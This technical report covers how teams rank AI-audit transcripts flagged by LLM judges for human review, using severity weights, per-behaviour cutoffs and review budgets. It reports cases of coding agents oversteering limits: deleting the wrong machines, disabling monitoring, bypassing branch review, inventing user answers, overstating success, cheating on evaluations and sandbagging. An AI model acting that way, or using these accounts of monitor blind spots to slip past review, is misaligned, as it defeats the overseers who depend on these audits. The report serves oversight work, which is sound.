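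Averaging different people's weights is risky because the result depends on which way the ratio is written. Suppose one manager says a severe miss counts 5 times as much as a moderate one, and another says 100 times, for an average of 52.5. They could also have said that a moderate miss counts 0.2 or 0.01 times as much as a severe one. Those figures average 0.105, which corresponds to a weight of about 9.5. The ambiguity disappears if both managers first express each kind of miss in reviewer hours. Otherwise, the team should keep both answers and check whether they lead to different reading lists.

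### OpenAI's severity levels

OpenAI already sorts its monitoring alerts by severity. By March 2026, its monitoring of internal coding agents had produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of trajectories (transcripts of agents at work), or at most one in 10,000, and no real alerts in the top tier. Higher-severity cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes, so reviewers in effect read the possibly grave ones first.

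The clearest definitions of severity come from OpenAI's July 2026 *GPT-5.6 System Card*, which uses levels from 0 to 4. Most misaligned behaviour in coding is of low severity, such as overstating confidence or success. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. In one example, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others, and unsaved work may have been lost. Level 4 applies only when the monitor judges the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI warns that these levels are not directly comparable with those in its earlier cards, so the March counts are best left out of any comparison.

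The step from 3 to 4 shows why the level numbers would make poor weights. Level 3 depends on what a user would object to, and level 4 on what the model was trying to do. A small, harmless step in a misaligned plan could be a 4, while a model that overreaches and wipes out a user's data gets a 3. A team that wants to know whether a model is scheming might give level 4 a weight of 1,000, while one that wants to prevent data loss might give level 4 a lower weight than level 3.

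OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how heavily minor flags can outnumber grave ones. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final turn of each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor then graded the new turns by severity. It flagged 13.62% of the tasks, or about 7,400, at level 1 or 2, and 34 at level 3 or higher.

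At 20 minutes each, reviewers could read all 34 serious flags in 11 hours, but the minor ones would take almost 2,500 hours. If reviewers drew 300 flags at random from both groups, they would see one or two serious ones. Reading the serious flags first is clearly right here because there are so few, but it relies on the monitor grading severity correctly. If only 0.5% of the minor flags deserved a level 3, they would include about 37 serious cases, more than the 34 flagged as serious. A team can check for this by reading a few hundred of the minor flags.

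Neither model received a level 4 flag. OpenAI reports that the monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in synthetic tests. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, level 4 behaviour that this monitor would catch probably occurs in fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks. Level 4 behaviour that it would miss could be more common.

### When "severe" has to be certain

A definition of severity also has to suit the purpose of the review. In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, looking for agents that oversold their success or evaded monitors by weakening or skipping checks on their work. They called a case severe if it was flagrant or consequential. In one severe case, an agent removed the review requirement from a protected code branch, merged its own unreviewed work and then restored the requirement. In another, the tool for questioning the user was broken, and the agent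 invented the user's answers to sixteen questions and recorded them as decisions. The user noticed and the damage was easy to undo, so that case was severe only because it was flagrant.

In the public part of their data, the researchers found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. They were measuring frequency, so they worked hard to avoid false positives. They rewrote the rubric after checking sessions the judge had marked severe, and had a second model argue against every severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it. The rubric asks for strong evidence of severity and tells the judge to answer "not severe" when in doubt.

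Telling a judge to dismiss doubtful cases is sensible for estimating a rate. If 2% of sessions are severe and the judge wrongly marks another 1% as severe, the published rate is 3%, or 1.5 times the true one. An audit team looking for cases to read should tell its judge to flag doubtful cases instead. If an ordinary miss counts as a loss of four hours and a severe one counts 20 times as much, the cost rule's threshold drops from 8.3% to 0.4%, so even a weak suspicion of a severe case justifies 20 minutes of reading. A judge told to dismiss doubtful cases would hide most of these. The rubric has a field for close calls, but it covers only whether the behaviour occurred, so reviewers couldn't use it to find cases that were nearly severe.

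The researchers' two criteria are still a useful starting point for weights, as long as the team keeps them separate. Flagrancy is better evidence of the model's dispositions than consequences are, because consequences depend more on what happened to be within the model's reach. Nothing real gets damaged in a simulated audit, so flagrancy should probably get more weight.

### Should a case count for less if nobody can fix it?

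Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add another factor to the ranking. They study language-model answers that people check before users see them, and rank the answers by

priority = risk × repairability × impact / cost of review

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and impact is a severity weight. Repairability is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how clearly the available evidence shows what to correct, and the second measures how close the correction is to being unique. A wrong figure that a reviewer can replace from the cited table scores 1 on both. An answer that applies a finding too broadly scores 0.3 on both, so its repairability is 0.09.

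They built a test set of 720 answers from public questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were wrong in one of five controlled ways, and half were correct answers written in a matching style. With time to review 20% of them, or 144, they compared ranking by risk alone with their full formula, using the same risk scores for both:

| Result at a 20% budget (lower is better) | Risk alone | Full formula |
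|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unread | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Wrong answers left unrepaired | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Severity-weighted share left unread | 0.549 | 0.668 |

The first row is little help in comparing the two rankings. There were 360 wrong answers and only 144 readings, so at least 216 wrong answers (60%) had to go unread. Both methods were at or near that minimum because nearly every answer they selected was wrong. But the full formula selected about 102 wrong answers that the data allowed someone to correct, while risk alone selected about 43.

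It achieved this by leaving more of the serious errors unread, which raised the severity-weighted share by 0.119. The breakdown by error type shows how:

| Error type | Repairability | Impact | Product | Left unread by the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
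| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

A wrong conclusion has the highest impact weight, but it ranks below a wrong number at the same risk. Reviewers saw no distorted scopes. To rank above a wrong number, a wrong conclusion would need an impact weight above 5, and a distorted scope would need one above 11. Park and colleagues set all these weights by hand and describe them as assumptions for the benchmark, not estimates of real usefulness.

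A smaller pilot with 200 answers added the two factors, repairability and impact (the severity weight), one at a time. A language model supplied the risk scores. Ranking by risk alone left 0.688 of the errors unread, weighted by severity. Multiplying risk by repairability pushed serious errors down the list and raised that share to 0.774. Multiplying by impact as well moved them back up and lowered the share to 0.643.

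There is a good case for weighting errors by repairability when the aim is to keep wrong answers from reaching users. An hour spent on an error that nobody can correct may achieve nothing, although Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives no credit for withholding a bad answer or passing it to someone else. Reviewers in an alignment audit, by contrast, want to learn what the model does rather than repair its transcripts. If a behaviour has no known fix, the developer arguably needs to hear about it more urgently.

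The measure would fit an audit badly because it can favor a random order over a perfect severity ranking. One of the benchmark's reference rankings uses the true labels to put the wrong answers with the highest impact first, much as an auditor with a perfect judge would. At the 20% budget, this ranking left 97.7% of the wrong answers unrepaired, while a random order left 91.1%.

The chance that reviewers will recognise a true case when they read it does belong in the formula, as it did in the cost rule. But including it carries the same danger as including repairability. Sandbagging that looks like honest failure would get a low priority in every audit, so reviewers would never read enough of it to get better at recognising it. A team that uses this factor should set aside some readings for behaviours it can't yet recognise reliably.

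### Starting from what the audit will conclude

Asking people how bad a miss would feel isn't the only way to get a weight. A team can also ask how much a missed case would change what it reports. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 by estimating its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated in more of the runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it had detected cheating:

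| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. But the table indicates how far missed cheats could move a result, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. If METR had missed all the cheating it found, its estimate would have been at least 24 times as high.

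The range covers all the detected cheats together, but some surely contributed more than others. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so a cheat on one of those probably matters far more than a cheat on a ten-minute task. A team can weight each doubtful run by how much the team's estimate changes when the run is counted as a success instead of a failure. If, hypothetically, one run would move the estimate by 0.1 hours and another by 2.7, the second deserves 27 times the weight. Reviewers should read it first unless it is at least 27 times less likely to be a cheat.

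The same method works for findings stated in words. Suppose an audit will report that sycophancy occurs in about 1.5% of transcripts and that nobody found any sabotage. One confirmed act of sabotage would make the sabotage finding false. If the team would describe sycophancy differently only once the rate reached 2%, changing the sycophancy finding would take 50 more cases in 10,000 transcripts. On that basis, one missed act of sabotage counts about as much as 50 missed cases of sycophancy. The weight drops once reviewers have confirmed one act of sabotage, because a second changes the report much less.

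This approach gives a high weight only to cases that could change a conclusion, and even a dramatic change in a number may not do that. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on any of the three estimates. One more missed cheat therefore probably mattered little to that conclusion, although it could have mattered a great deal to the time horizon itself.

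### Checking whether the weight changes the reading list

Before people argue over whether a grave miss counts 10 or 20 times as much as an ordinary one, the team should find out whether the answer would change what it reads. In the invented audit, it can rank the transcripts at every possible weight and note where the top 300 change:

| Weight of a grave miss | Possibly grave transcripts read | Grave cases found | Other cases found |
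|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11.5 | 123.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 40 | 13 | 122 |
| 1.5 to 9 | 80 | 17 | 116 |
| 9 to 24 | 120 | 17.7 | 110 |
| 24 to 120 | 200 | 19 | 78 |
| 120 to 247 | 210 | 19.03 | 74 |
| Over 247 | 300 | 19.3 | 0 |

Any weight from 9 to 24 gives the same list, so there is no reason to argue over 10 or 20. The lists for weights of 5 and 20 differ in 40 of the 300 transcripts, and the higher weight finds 0.7 more severe cases and six fewer ordinary ones. Any weight above 1.5 achieves most of the gain in severe cases. The two managers who said 5 and 100 have a difference worth discussing, because a weight of 100 would find two more severe cases but 38 fewer ordinary ones than a weight of 5.

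Some comparisons favor the same model at every weight. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol at level 3 or higher and 30% fewer at levels 1 and 2. Astra's weighted total is therefore between 30% and 53% lower, whatever weight the serious flags get.

Park and colleagues ran a similar test on their repairability figures. When they added random changes of up to 0.1 to the underlying numbers, using the full formula always left fewer errors unrepaired than using risk alone. With changes of up to 0.3, it did so in 84% of trials. The advantage disappeared when they raised all the numbers by 0.2. They did not vary the impact weights of 1, 2 and 3 in these tests, so the results don't show how much the ranking depends on severity.

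Priority is the product of probability and weight, so the probabilities need the same treatment as the weights. In the invented audit, 2 of the 120 possibly grave transcripts scoring 5 are true cases. A real team would have to estimate that share from very few confirmed examples and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If only one of the 120 were a true case, the weight on a grave miss would have to exceed 18, instead of 9, to justify reading any of them.

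## One cutoff for all behaviours or one for each

Petri's judge gives a transcript 36 or more scores, so a team also has to decide how high each score must be before someone reads the transcript. The simplest rule is to read any transcript with at least one score of 7 or more. The trouble is that every added score brings its own false flags. If each of 36 scores wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless transcripts with at least one flag is

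1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30%

About 2,975 of the 9,800 harmless transcripts would be wrongly flagged, and reading them at 20 minutes each would take 992 hours. To keep the overall share of harmless transcripts wrongly flagged at 5%, each score could wrongly flag only 0.14% of them.

Five of the 36 scores on Anthropic's list don't belong in the rule, because two rate good qualities of the target and three describe the audit itself. Dropping them lowers the overall share only to 27%.

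Correlation between the scores lowers the overall share further. If every score went wrong on the same transcripts, the share would be 1%, and if no two scores ever went wrong on the same transcript, it would be 36%. Real judges probably fall between 1% and 30%, because a general impression of a text tends to push all its scores in the same direction, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in essay scoring. After a statistical model had accounted for essay quality, the correlation between one judge's scores on different traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If errors in an audit follow a bell curve with the same correlation between every pair of scores, a correlation of 0.15 gives an overall share of 25%, 0.26 gives 22% and 0.49 gives 15%. These figures are rough because the measured halo effect depends heavily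 on the statistical model. For the same human raters, it was 0 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

Petri's judge scores every dimension in one reading of a transcript, which makes halo effects more likely, where the score on one dimension influences the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its language-model judges score one criterion at a time in the main runs, as earlier work recommends to avoid this problem. An audit team that did the same might get better individual scores but still have more transcripts to read, because the judge's errors would be more independent across dimensions and so spread over more transcripts.

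### What the next hour is worth

A team with several behaviours to look for has one pool of hours. What it gains from spending one more hour on a behaviour is

value of the next hour = severity weight × marginal precision / hours per reading

Suppose the next hour of review is worth 2 if spent on sabotage and 1 if spent on flattery. Moving an hour from flattery to sabotage then gains about 1. Each such move takes reviewers further down the sabotage list, where true cases are rarer, and leaves more promising transcripts unread on the flattery list, so the two values get closer. The best split is where they are equal, because moving another hour would gain nothing.

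In symbols, let Tᵢ(hᵢ) be the number of true cases of behaviour i that reviewers find in hᵢ hours, and wᵢ its severity weight. The team maximises the sum of wᵢTᵢ(hᵢ) while the hours add up to its budget. At the maximum, every behaviour that gets some but not all of the hours it could use satisfies

wᵢ × pᵢ / tᵢ = λ

where pᵢ is the marginal precision, tᵢ the hours per reading and λ a single number for the whole audit. If even the highest-scoring transcripts for a behaviour are worth less than λ per hour, the behaviour gets no hours.

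Suppose behaviour A has a weight of 10 and takes 30 minutes per reading, while behaviour B has a weight of 1 and takes 10 minutes. At a marginal precision of 0.06, the next hour on A is worth 10 × 0.06 / 0.5 = 1.2. The next hour on B is worth the same at a marginal precision of 0.20, since 1 × 0.20 / (1/6) = 1.2. A team that stops reading for B when one transcript in five is a true case should therefore keep reading for A until only about one in seventeen is. The stopping precision for B is 3.3 times that for A because A has ten times the weight but each reading takes three times as long.

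λ also tests the budget, as the implied price of a miss did for a single behaviour. If missing a case of B costs four hours, an hour worth 1.2 prevents losses of 4.8 hours, so the team should ask for more reviewers.

Facebook has used a similar measure to run its content moderation. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) defines the review value of a job as the rate of bad experiences it prevents relative to the cost and effort of the review. A simple version depends on how many people will probably see the post, how severe the violation is and how long the review takes. The aim is to get the most review value from a fixed supply of reviewer time. Reviews can take from a few seconds to many minutes, so a ranking that ignored time would put many jobs in the wrong order.

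### Filling the budget band by band

A team can apply the rule without any calculus:

1. Give each behaviour a severity weight, and time a few readings.
2. Divide each behaviour's transcripts into bands by score. Read a sample from each band to estimate the share of true cases.
3. Calculate the value per hour of every band.
4. Put the bands of all behaviours in one list, highest value first, and read down it until the hours run out.
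5. Update the shares as results come in, and re-sort the list.

If a lower score band seems to contain a larger share of true cases than a higher band for the same behaviour, the most likely reason is small samples, and the team should merge the two bands until it has read more.

This example reuses the invented audit's judge scores for B, which has 200 true cases, but reading a transcript now takes 10 minutes. A has its own set of scores and 20 true cases. The judge tends to give A lower scores, seldom above 7. The team still has 100 hours, and we assume for now that no transcript matters for both behaviours.

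| Band (invented audit) | Transcripts | True cases | Marginal precision | Value per hour | Hours so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 9–10 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 12 | 2.5 |
| A, 8 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 6 | 7.5 |
| B, 9–10 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 4.8 | 24 |
| A, 7 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 4 | 32 |
| A, 6 | 20 | 3 | 15% | 3 | 42 |
| B, 8 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 2.4 | 58 |
| A, 5 | 50 | 3 | 6% | 1.2 | 83 |
| B, 7 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.9 | 117 |
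| B, 6 | 264 | 24 | 9% | 0.5 | 161 |
| A, 3–4 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 0.2 | 361 |

The team runs out of hours halfway through the B transcripts scoring 7, having found 15 cases of A and 135 of B, a weighted total of 285. The values per hour for A and B don't match exactly at the end because the score bands are coarse, but no unread transcript is worth more per hour than any the team has read.

Three simpler rules, given the same 100 hours, all find less:

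| Rule (invented audit) | Hours on A | Cases of A | Cases of B | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value per hour | 50 | 15 | 135 | 285 |
| Equal recall (71%) | 43 | 14.1 | 141.4 | 283 |
| Equal false positive rates (1.1%) | 62 | 15.2 | 124.6 | 277 |
| Same cutoff (7, plus a third of the 6s) | 18 | 10 | 158 | 258 |

Using the same cutoff for both behaviours does worst because a transcript that scores 5 on A is worth more reading time than one that scores 7 on B. With equal false positive rates, the team reads some A transcripts that score 3 or 4, worth 0.2 an hour, and skips B transcripts worth 0.9. Equal false positive rates also don't give equal recall. METR found that, at the same false positive rate, its monitors caught more of the reward hacking than of the sandbagging.

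Equal recall comes close to the best split here by luck. It doesn't depend on weights or reading times, so the team would read the same transcripts even if A had a weight of 2. The best split would then give A only 25 hours, and equal recall would do 5% worse.

### Cutoffs tuned separately and together

Having a cutoff for each score can be worse than having one for all of them if the team tunes each in isolation. Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, tested this on Korean comments with scores for nine kinds of hate speech. Their system removed a comment if any score passed its cutoff, and they looked for the highest recall at a required precision:

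| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 95% | Recall at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff of 0.5 for all nine scores | 90.7% | Missed the target | Missed the target |
| Nine cutoffs, tuned one by one | 67.3% | 48.8% | 32.2% |
| Nine cutoffs, tuned together | 94.4% | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| One model trained on the final decision | 90.7% | 86.9% | 78.6% |

Tuning the cutoffs one at a time probably did badly because it couldn't trade a stricter cutoff on one score for a looser one on another. In an audit, λ links the cutoffs, because a team that loosens the cutoff for behaviour A has fewer review hours left for behaviour B.

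The comparison is somewhat unfair to the common cutoff. Son and colleagues fixed it at 0.5, and a higher cutoff might have met the stricter targets. They also appear to have tuned and tested the cutoffs on the same comments, which favours the methods with more cutoffs to adjust.

Fraiman and Fraiman extend their capacity rule to several rare classes, with a separate cutoff for each. Each class has its own cap on the share of cases the classifier may assign to it. Within those caps, the classifier maximises the sum of the recalls for the rare classes and the share of ordinary cases it gets right, with equal weight on every term.

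Fixing each behaviour's cap in advance is a poor fit for an audit with one pool of hours. Hours can't move from one behaviour to another, so the team has to know the best split before it starts. Weighting each behaviour's recall equally also makes individual cases of rarer behaviours count for more. With 20 cases of A and 200 of B, finding one case adds 5 percentage points to A's recall or half a point to B's, so a case of A counts ten times as much as a case of B. That happens to match the severity weights here, but with only two cases of A, each would count a hundred times as much, even if A were mild.

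The credit for ordinary cases also changes the original rule, because a false flag now lowers the total. The best classifier therefore flags a transcript only if its score is more common among true cases than among harmless ones. In the invented audit, this excludes B transcripts scoring 5 or less, even if the cap has room for them. The classifier also assigns each case to a single class, although a transcript can show two behaviours.

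### Transcripts flagged for two behaviours

If one reading can settle both suspicions, the transcript deserves a higher place than either suspicion would give it:

value per hour = (weight of A × chance of A + weight of B × chance of B) / hours for one reading

Suppose a transcript scores 5 on A and 7 on B. Checking it for A alone is worth 1.2 per hour, and checking it for B alone is worth 0.9. If one 30-minute reading settles both, the review is worth (10 × 0.06 + 0.15) / 0.5 = 1.5 per hour. If reviewers have to check for the two behaviours one after the other, which takes 40 minutes, it is worth 1.1 per hour, so checking for both has no advantage over checking for A alone.

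Reviewers can also spend too long on a transcript flagged for both behaviours. A transcript scoring 3 on A and 7 on B is worth 0.9 an hour as a ten-minute check for B. Checking for A as well adds 20 minutes for a 1% chance of a case, worth 0.3 an hour, so the reviewer should check only for B.

The formula takes each chance from its own table, so it treats a high score on B as irrelevant to A. But an agent that deceives its user may also be more likely to commit sabotage, which would make a double flag stronger evidence. A halo effect in the judge would make it weaker, because one wrong impression could have raised both scores.

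Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, avoid the assumption by treating common combinations of alerts as separate types. They studied access to patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where more than 30,000 alerts arise on a workday. An employee who opens his wife's record can trigger one alert for a shared surname and another for a shared address. Including such combinations, the study had seven alert types. Surname-only alerts averaged 183 a day and surname-and-address alerts 15. An audit team could likewise make a band for transcripts that score high on both deception and sabotage, and measure its share of true cases directly. With 36 scores there are 630 possible pairs, so only the most common are worth making bands for.

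With enough labelled transcripts, a team can fit one model that converts several scores into a probability. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) found that this usually worked better than calibrating a single score, including on both of its real datasets.

### Too few cases to fit a cutoff

A common cutoff is easiest to defend when behaviours are rare. Suppose a team has ten confirmed cases of a behaviour and eight reach the cutoff. The estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, and one case scored differently would move the estimate by ten points.

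The shares in each band are just as uncertain. If reviewers read all 50 of the A transcripts scoring 5 and find three true cases, the rate they should expect in similar transcripts could be anywhere from 1.3% to 16.5%. The value per hour could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 3.3, so the band could belong below the B transcripts scoring 6 or above those scoring 8. A ranking based on 36 such columns would mostly reflect noise. Social networks have the same shortage of labels on a larger scale. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) reports that hundreds of classifiers, one for each group of policies, process every item, but people have labelled relatively few.

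A pooled score needs much less data than separate scores for each behaviour. Petri already has one called "concerning", for anything concretely concerning or dangerous, and a broader one called "needs_attention". If ten behaviours have ten confirmed cases each, a single cutoff on a pooled score can use all 100. If 80 of them score above the cutoff, the interval for recall narrows to 71–87%. A pooled score also avoids accumulating false flags from 36 separate scores, and it may catch behaviour that nobody thought to list. In the hate-speech test, the one model trained on the final decision beat all the sets of cutoffs at the two stricter targets, though that training gave it an advantage.

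But overall recall can be high even when the judge misses most cases of one behaviour. If a pooled cutoff catches 171 of 190 cases of flattery and two of ten cases of sabotage, its overall recall is 86.5%. A pooled cutoff can also miss transcripts with a clear problem of one kind, like the manic-episode run, which scored lower for "concerning" than for sycophancy.

A team can build its own pooled score by multiplying each behaviour's probability by its severity weight and adding up the results. Each raw score must first be converted to a probability. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) makes the same point about social networks that combine classifiers for hostile speech and graphic images into one "badness" score. Dividing the pooled score by reading time again gives the value per hour. A single cutoff on that value amounts to a different cutoff on each raw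 score, so a team with good probabilities doesn't have to choose between pooled and separate cutoffs.

### Borrowing strength

Between fitting every behaviour alone and lumping them all together, a team can start each estimate from the average of similar behaviours and let its own cases pull it away. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. A simple version is

estimated share = (true cases found + k × average share) / (transcripts read + k)

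where k is the number of readings the average is worth. Suppose that 2% of transcripts scoring 5 on comparable behaviours are true cases, and the team sets k at 50. Three finds in 50 readings for A then give an estimate of (3 + 1) / (50 + 50) = 4% instead of 6%. The band's value falls from 1.2 to 0.8 an hour, just below the B transcripts scoring 7. For a behaviour with five readings and no finds, the estimate is 1.8% instead of zero, so the team doesn't write it off after an unlucky start.

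The more the behaviours differ from one another, the smaller k should be. The method does the most harm to behaviours that are unlike the rest. For example, if the judge keeps giving low scores to real sabotage, averaging sabotage with flattery and broken tool calls will make low sabotage scores look safer than they are.

The closest experiment pooled data across reviewers instead of behaviours. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) simulated nine fraud analysts who reviewed alerts about suspicious bank account applications. The analysts made different kinds of mistakes, and each could take only about a tenth of the alerts, with a classifier deciding the last tenth. The training data included about 2,900 past verdicts per analyst, with at most one verdict per application. Their method, DeCCaF, used a single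 model to predict how likely each analyst was to be right about each alert. A solver then assigned alerts in batches, within everyone's limits. The rival method fitted a separate model for each analyst and sent each alert to the most promising analyst who still had time.

When a missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer and the alert system flagged 5% of honest applications, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with the separate models and 3.40 with DeCCaF. These figures count a missed fraud as 1. With 15% of honest applications flagged, the separate models did no better than random assignment (3.55 against 3.5), while the cost with DeCCaF was 3.19. DeCCaF significantly beat the separate models in five of six scenarios and cut costs by an average of 8.4%.

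Alves and colleagues attribute DeCCaF's advantage to its joint model, but the two methods also assign alerts differently, so the experiment can't separate the effects. At the highest relative cost of a wrong rejection, the separate models gave better-calibrated probabilities but still led to higher misclassification costs, which suggests that the solver accounts for some of the advantage. DeCCaF did no better than random assignment in the sixth scenario, where its predictions of who would be right were worse than chance and no solver could have made good use of them.

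Audit teams with specialist reviewers could assign transcripts this way. But Alves and colleagues warn that sending the hardest cases to the best analyst makes that analyst's record look worse. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which also provides fair data for the next round of training.

### A minimum number of readings for each behaviour

The value rule can give nearly all the hours to a common, mild behaviour. In the example so far, A already gets 100 readings, so guaranteeing it at least 100 changes nothing. Each extra hour on A gains 0.2 points but loses 0.9 elsewhere, and a minimum of 120 readings would reduce the 285-point total by 7.

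Now suppose the target model flatters users constantly and B has 1,000 true cases instead of 200. B transcripts scoring 8 are now worth 4.7 an hour, more than A transcripts scoring 7. The team reads only 15 transcripts for A and finds six of the 20 cases. A minimum, or floor, changes this:

| Minimum readings for A (invented audit) | Cases of A | Cases of B | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the rule gives 15) | 6 | 507 | 567 |
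| 30 | 9 | 472 | 562 |
| 50 | 12 | 425 | 545 |
| 100 | 15 | 287 | 437 |

A floor of 50 doubles the number of grave cases found and lowers the weighted total by 4%. A floor of 100 finds three more grave cases but lowers the weighted total by 23%.

Every floor in the table is a loss under the team's own weights, so anyone defending a floor has to explain what the weights leave out. For example, a fixed weight counts the 500th case of flattery as much as the first. The team could correct this directly by lowering B's weight after, say, 100 confirmed cases, but a floor is easier to write into an audit plan. A floor also produces labelled transcripts for A, without which the estimates that keep A at the bottom of the list never improve.

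Another argument is that opponents can adapt. In their hospital study, Yan and colleagues simulated employees who knew the auditing policy and chose which records to open accordingly. Checking alerts one type at a time, starting with the most damaging, did very poorly because the employees could predict which violations would go unchecked. A policy that randomised the order and limited the time for each type did much better. The researchers made up the payoffs and assumed that every employee might be malicious, so the size of the gain means little. A model under audit usually doesn't know which transcripts people read. But developers fix what reviewers find, so a behaviour that nobody checks for could survive from one version to the next.

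*Robust and fair work allocation* (2022) shows how a social network with enough moderators can cover the predicted demand in every category first and then divide the spare capacity fairly. An audit team rarely has spare capacity. If it reads 30 random transcripts from a score band and finds no true cases, it can be fairly confident that they make up less than 10% of the band. At 20 minutes a transcript, doing this for 36 behaviours would take 360 hours, so a team with 100 hours could check at most 10 behaviours this way.

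## Whether judge scores are precise enough for the rules

This report has so far taken the judge's scores at face value when making reading lists, but the three rules depend on those scores to different degrees. The capacity rule only requires the scores to rank transcripts well. The recall rule also requires true cases in the new audit to score as they did in the set the team used to measure recall. If a new model's misbehaviour is harder to spot, a cutoff of 6 will catch fewer than 87% of its true cases. The cost rule requires calibrated scores, or at least a good estimate of the share of transcripts at each score that are true cases. That share also depends on the base rate and on how harmless transcripts score, so it goes out of date most easily.

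Even for the capacity rule, the order has to be good in the right place. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove that if a team averages recall over every possible review budget, from reading nothing to reading everything, then

average recall = base rate / 2 + (1 − base rate) × AUROC

The invented judge has an AUROC of 0.96, so its recall averages 95% across all possible numbers of readings, but its recall is 67.5% when the team reads 300 transcripts. A new judge could raise the AUROC by more accurately ranking the 8,400 transcripts that score below 5, and the team would still read the same 300.

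### Breaking ties at the cutoff

In the invented audit, 200 transcripts score exactly 7 and the team has time to review 100 of them. If it picks the 100 at random, it will find 15 of the 30 true cases among the 200 on average, and usually between 10 and 20. With a perfect tie-break, it would find all 30, raising recall from 67.5% to 75%.

One advantage of random draws is that the share of true cases among the 7s that reviewers read is a fair estimate of the share among those they leave. The team needs that estimate to work out its marginal precision. Reading ties in file order is worse than either option because, if the file lists transcripts by scenario, reviewers may read every run of one scenario and none of another.

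The judge's token probabilities can often separate tied transcripts without running the judge again. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the written score is usually just the most likely one. Suppose two transcripts both have a 60% probability of a 7, with the other 40% on 9 for the first and on 3 for the second. Both score 7, but their probability-weighted averages are 7.8 and 5.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that such averages can separate responses with the same most likely score.

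*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using a judge's average score with using its most likely score. It tested four judge models on pairs of answers for which people had a known preference, and the average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, the most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Within those ties, the average favoured the better answer 72% and 69% of the time respectively, compared with 50% expected by chance. Asking GPT-4o for a score out of 99 instead did not reduce ties, which occurred in 20% of pairs.

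If a tie-break were right 72% of the time on the invented 7s, and its values followed bell curves, the team would find about 23 of the 30 true cases instead of 15. I expect a smaller gain in practice, because two answers to one question are easier to compare than transcripts of different scenarios.

The gain also depends on whether the judge writes an explanation before scoring each answer. When GPT-4o did so, the spread of its probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were slightly more accurate without the explanation (88.0% against 87.4% on one benchmark). These answers were short, though, and a judge may need to reason before it can score a long agent transcript.

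Judges that answer only yes or no gain the most from ranking by the probability of "yes" instead of the verdict. In six tests by Gulati and Wunder, this raised the AUROC from a range of 0.52 to 0.70 to a range of 0.70 to 0.87. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and many were exactly equal. But the largest group of tied answers contained only 173 of 4,883, and at most two answers tied at a cutoff that flagged 5%. Bunched scores like those of METR's monitors may therefore still give a usable ranking.

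### Where to spend repeated judgments

If a provider doesn't return token probabilities, the team can have the judge score the same transcript several times and average the results, which also reduces noise in the scores.

In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) describe a way to divide a fixed number of judge calls among many items, with the aim of minimizing the largest error in any item's average score. Their method first scores every item a few times to estimate how much its scores vary. It then gives each further call to the item with the largest estimated variance divided by the number of calls that item has already received.

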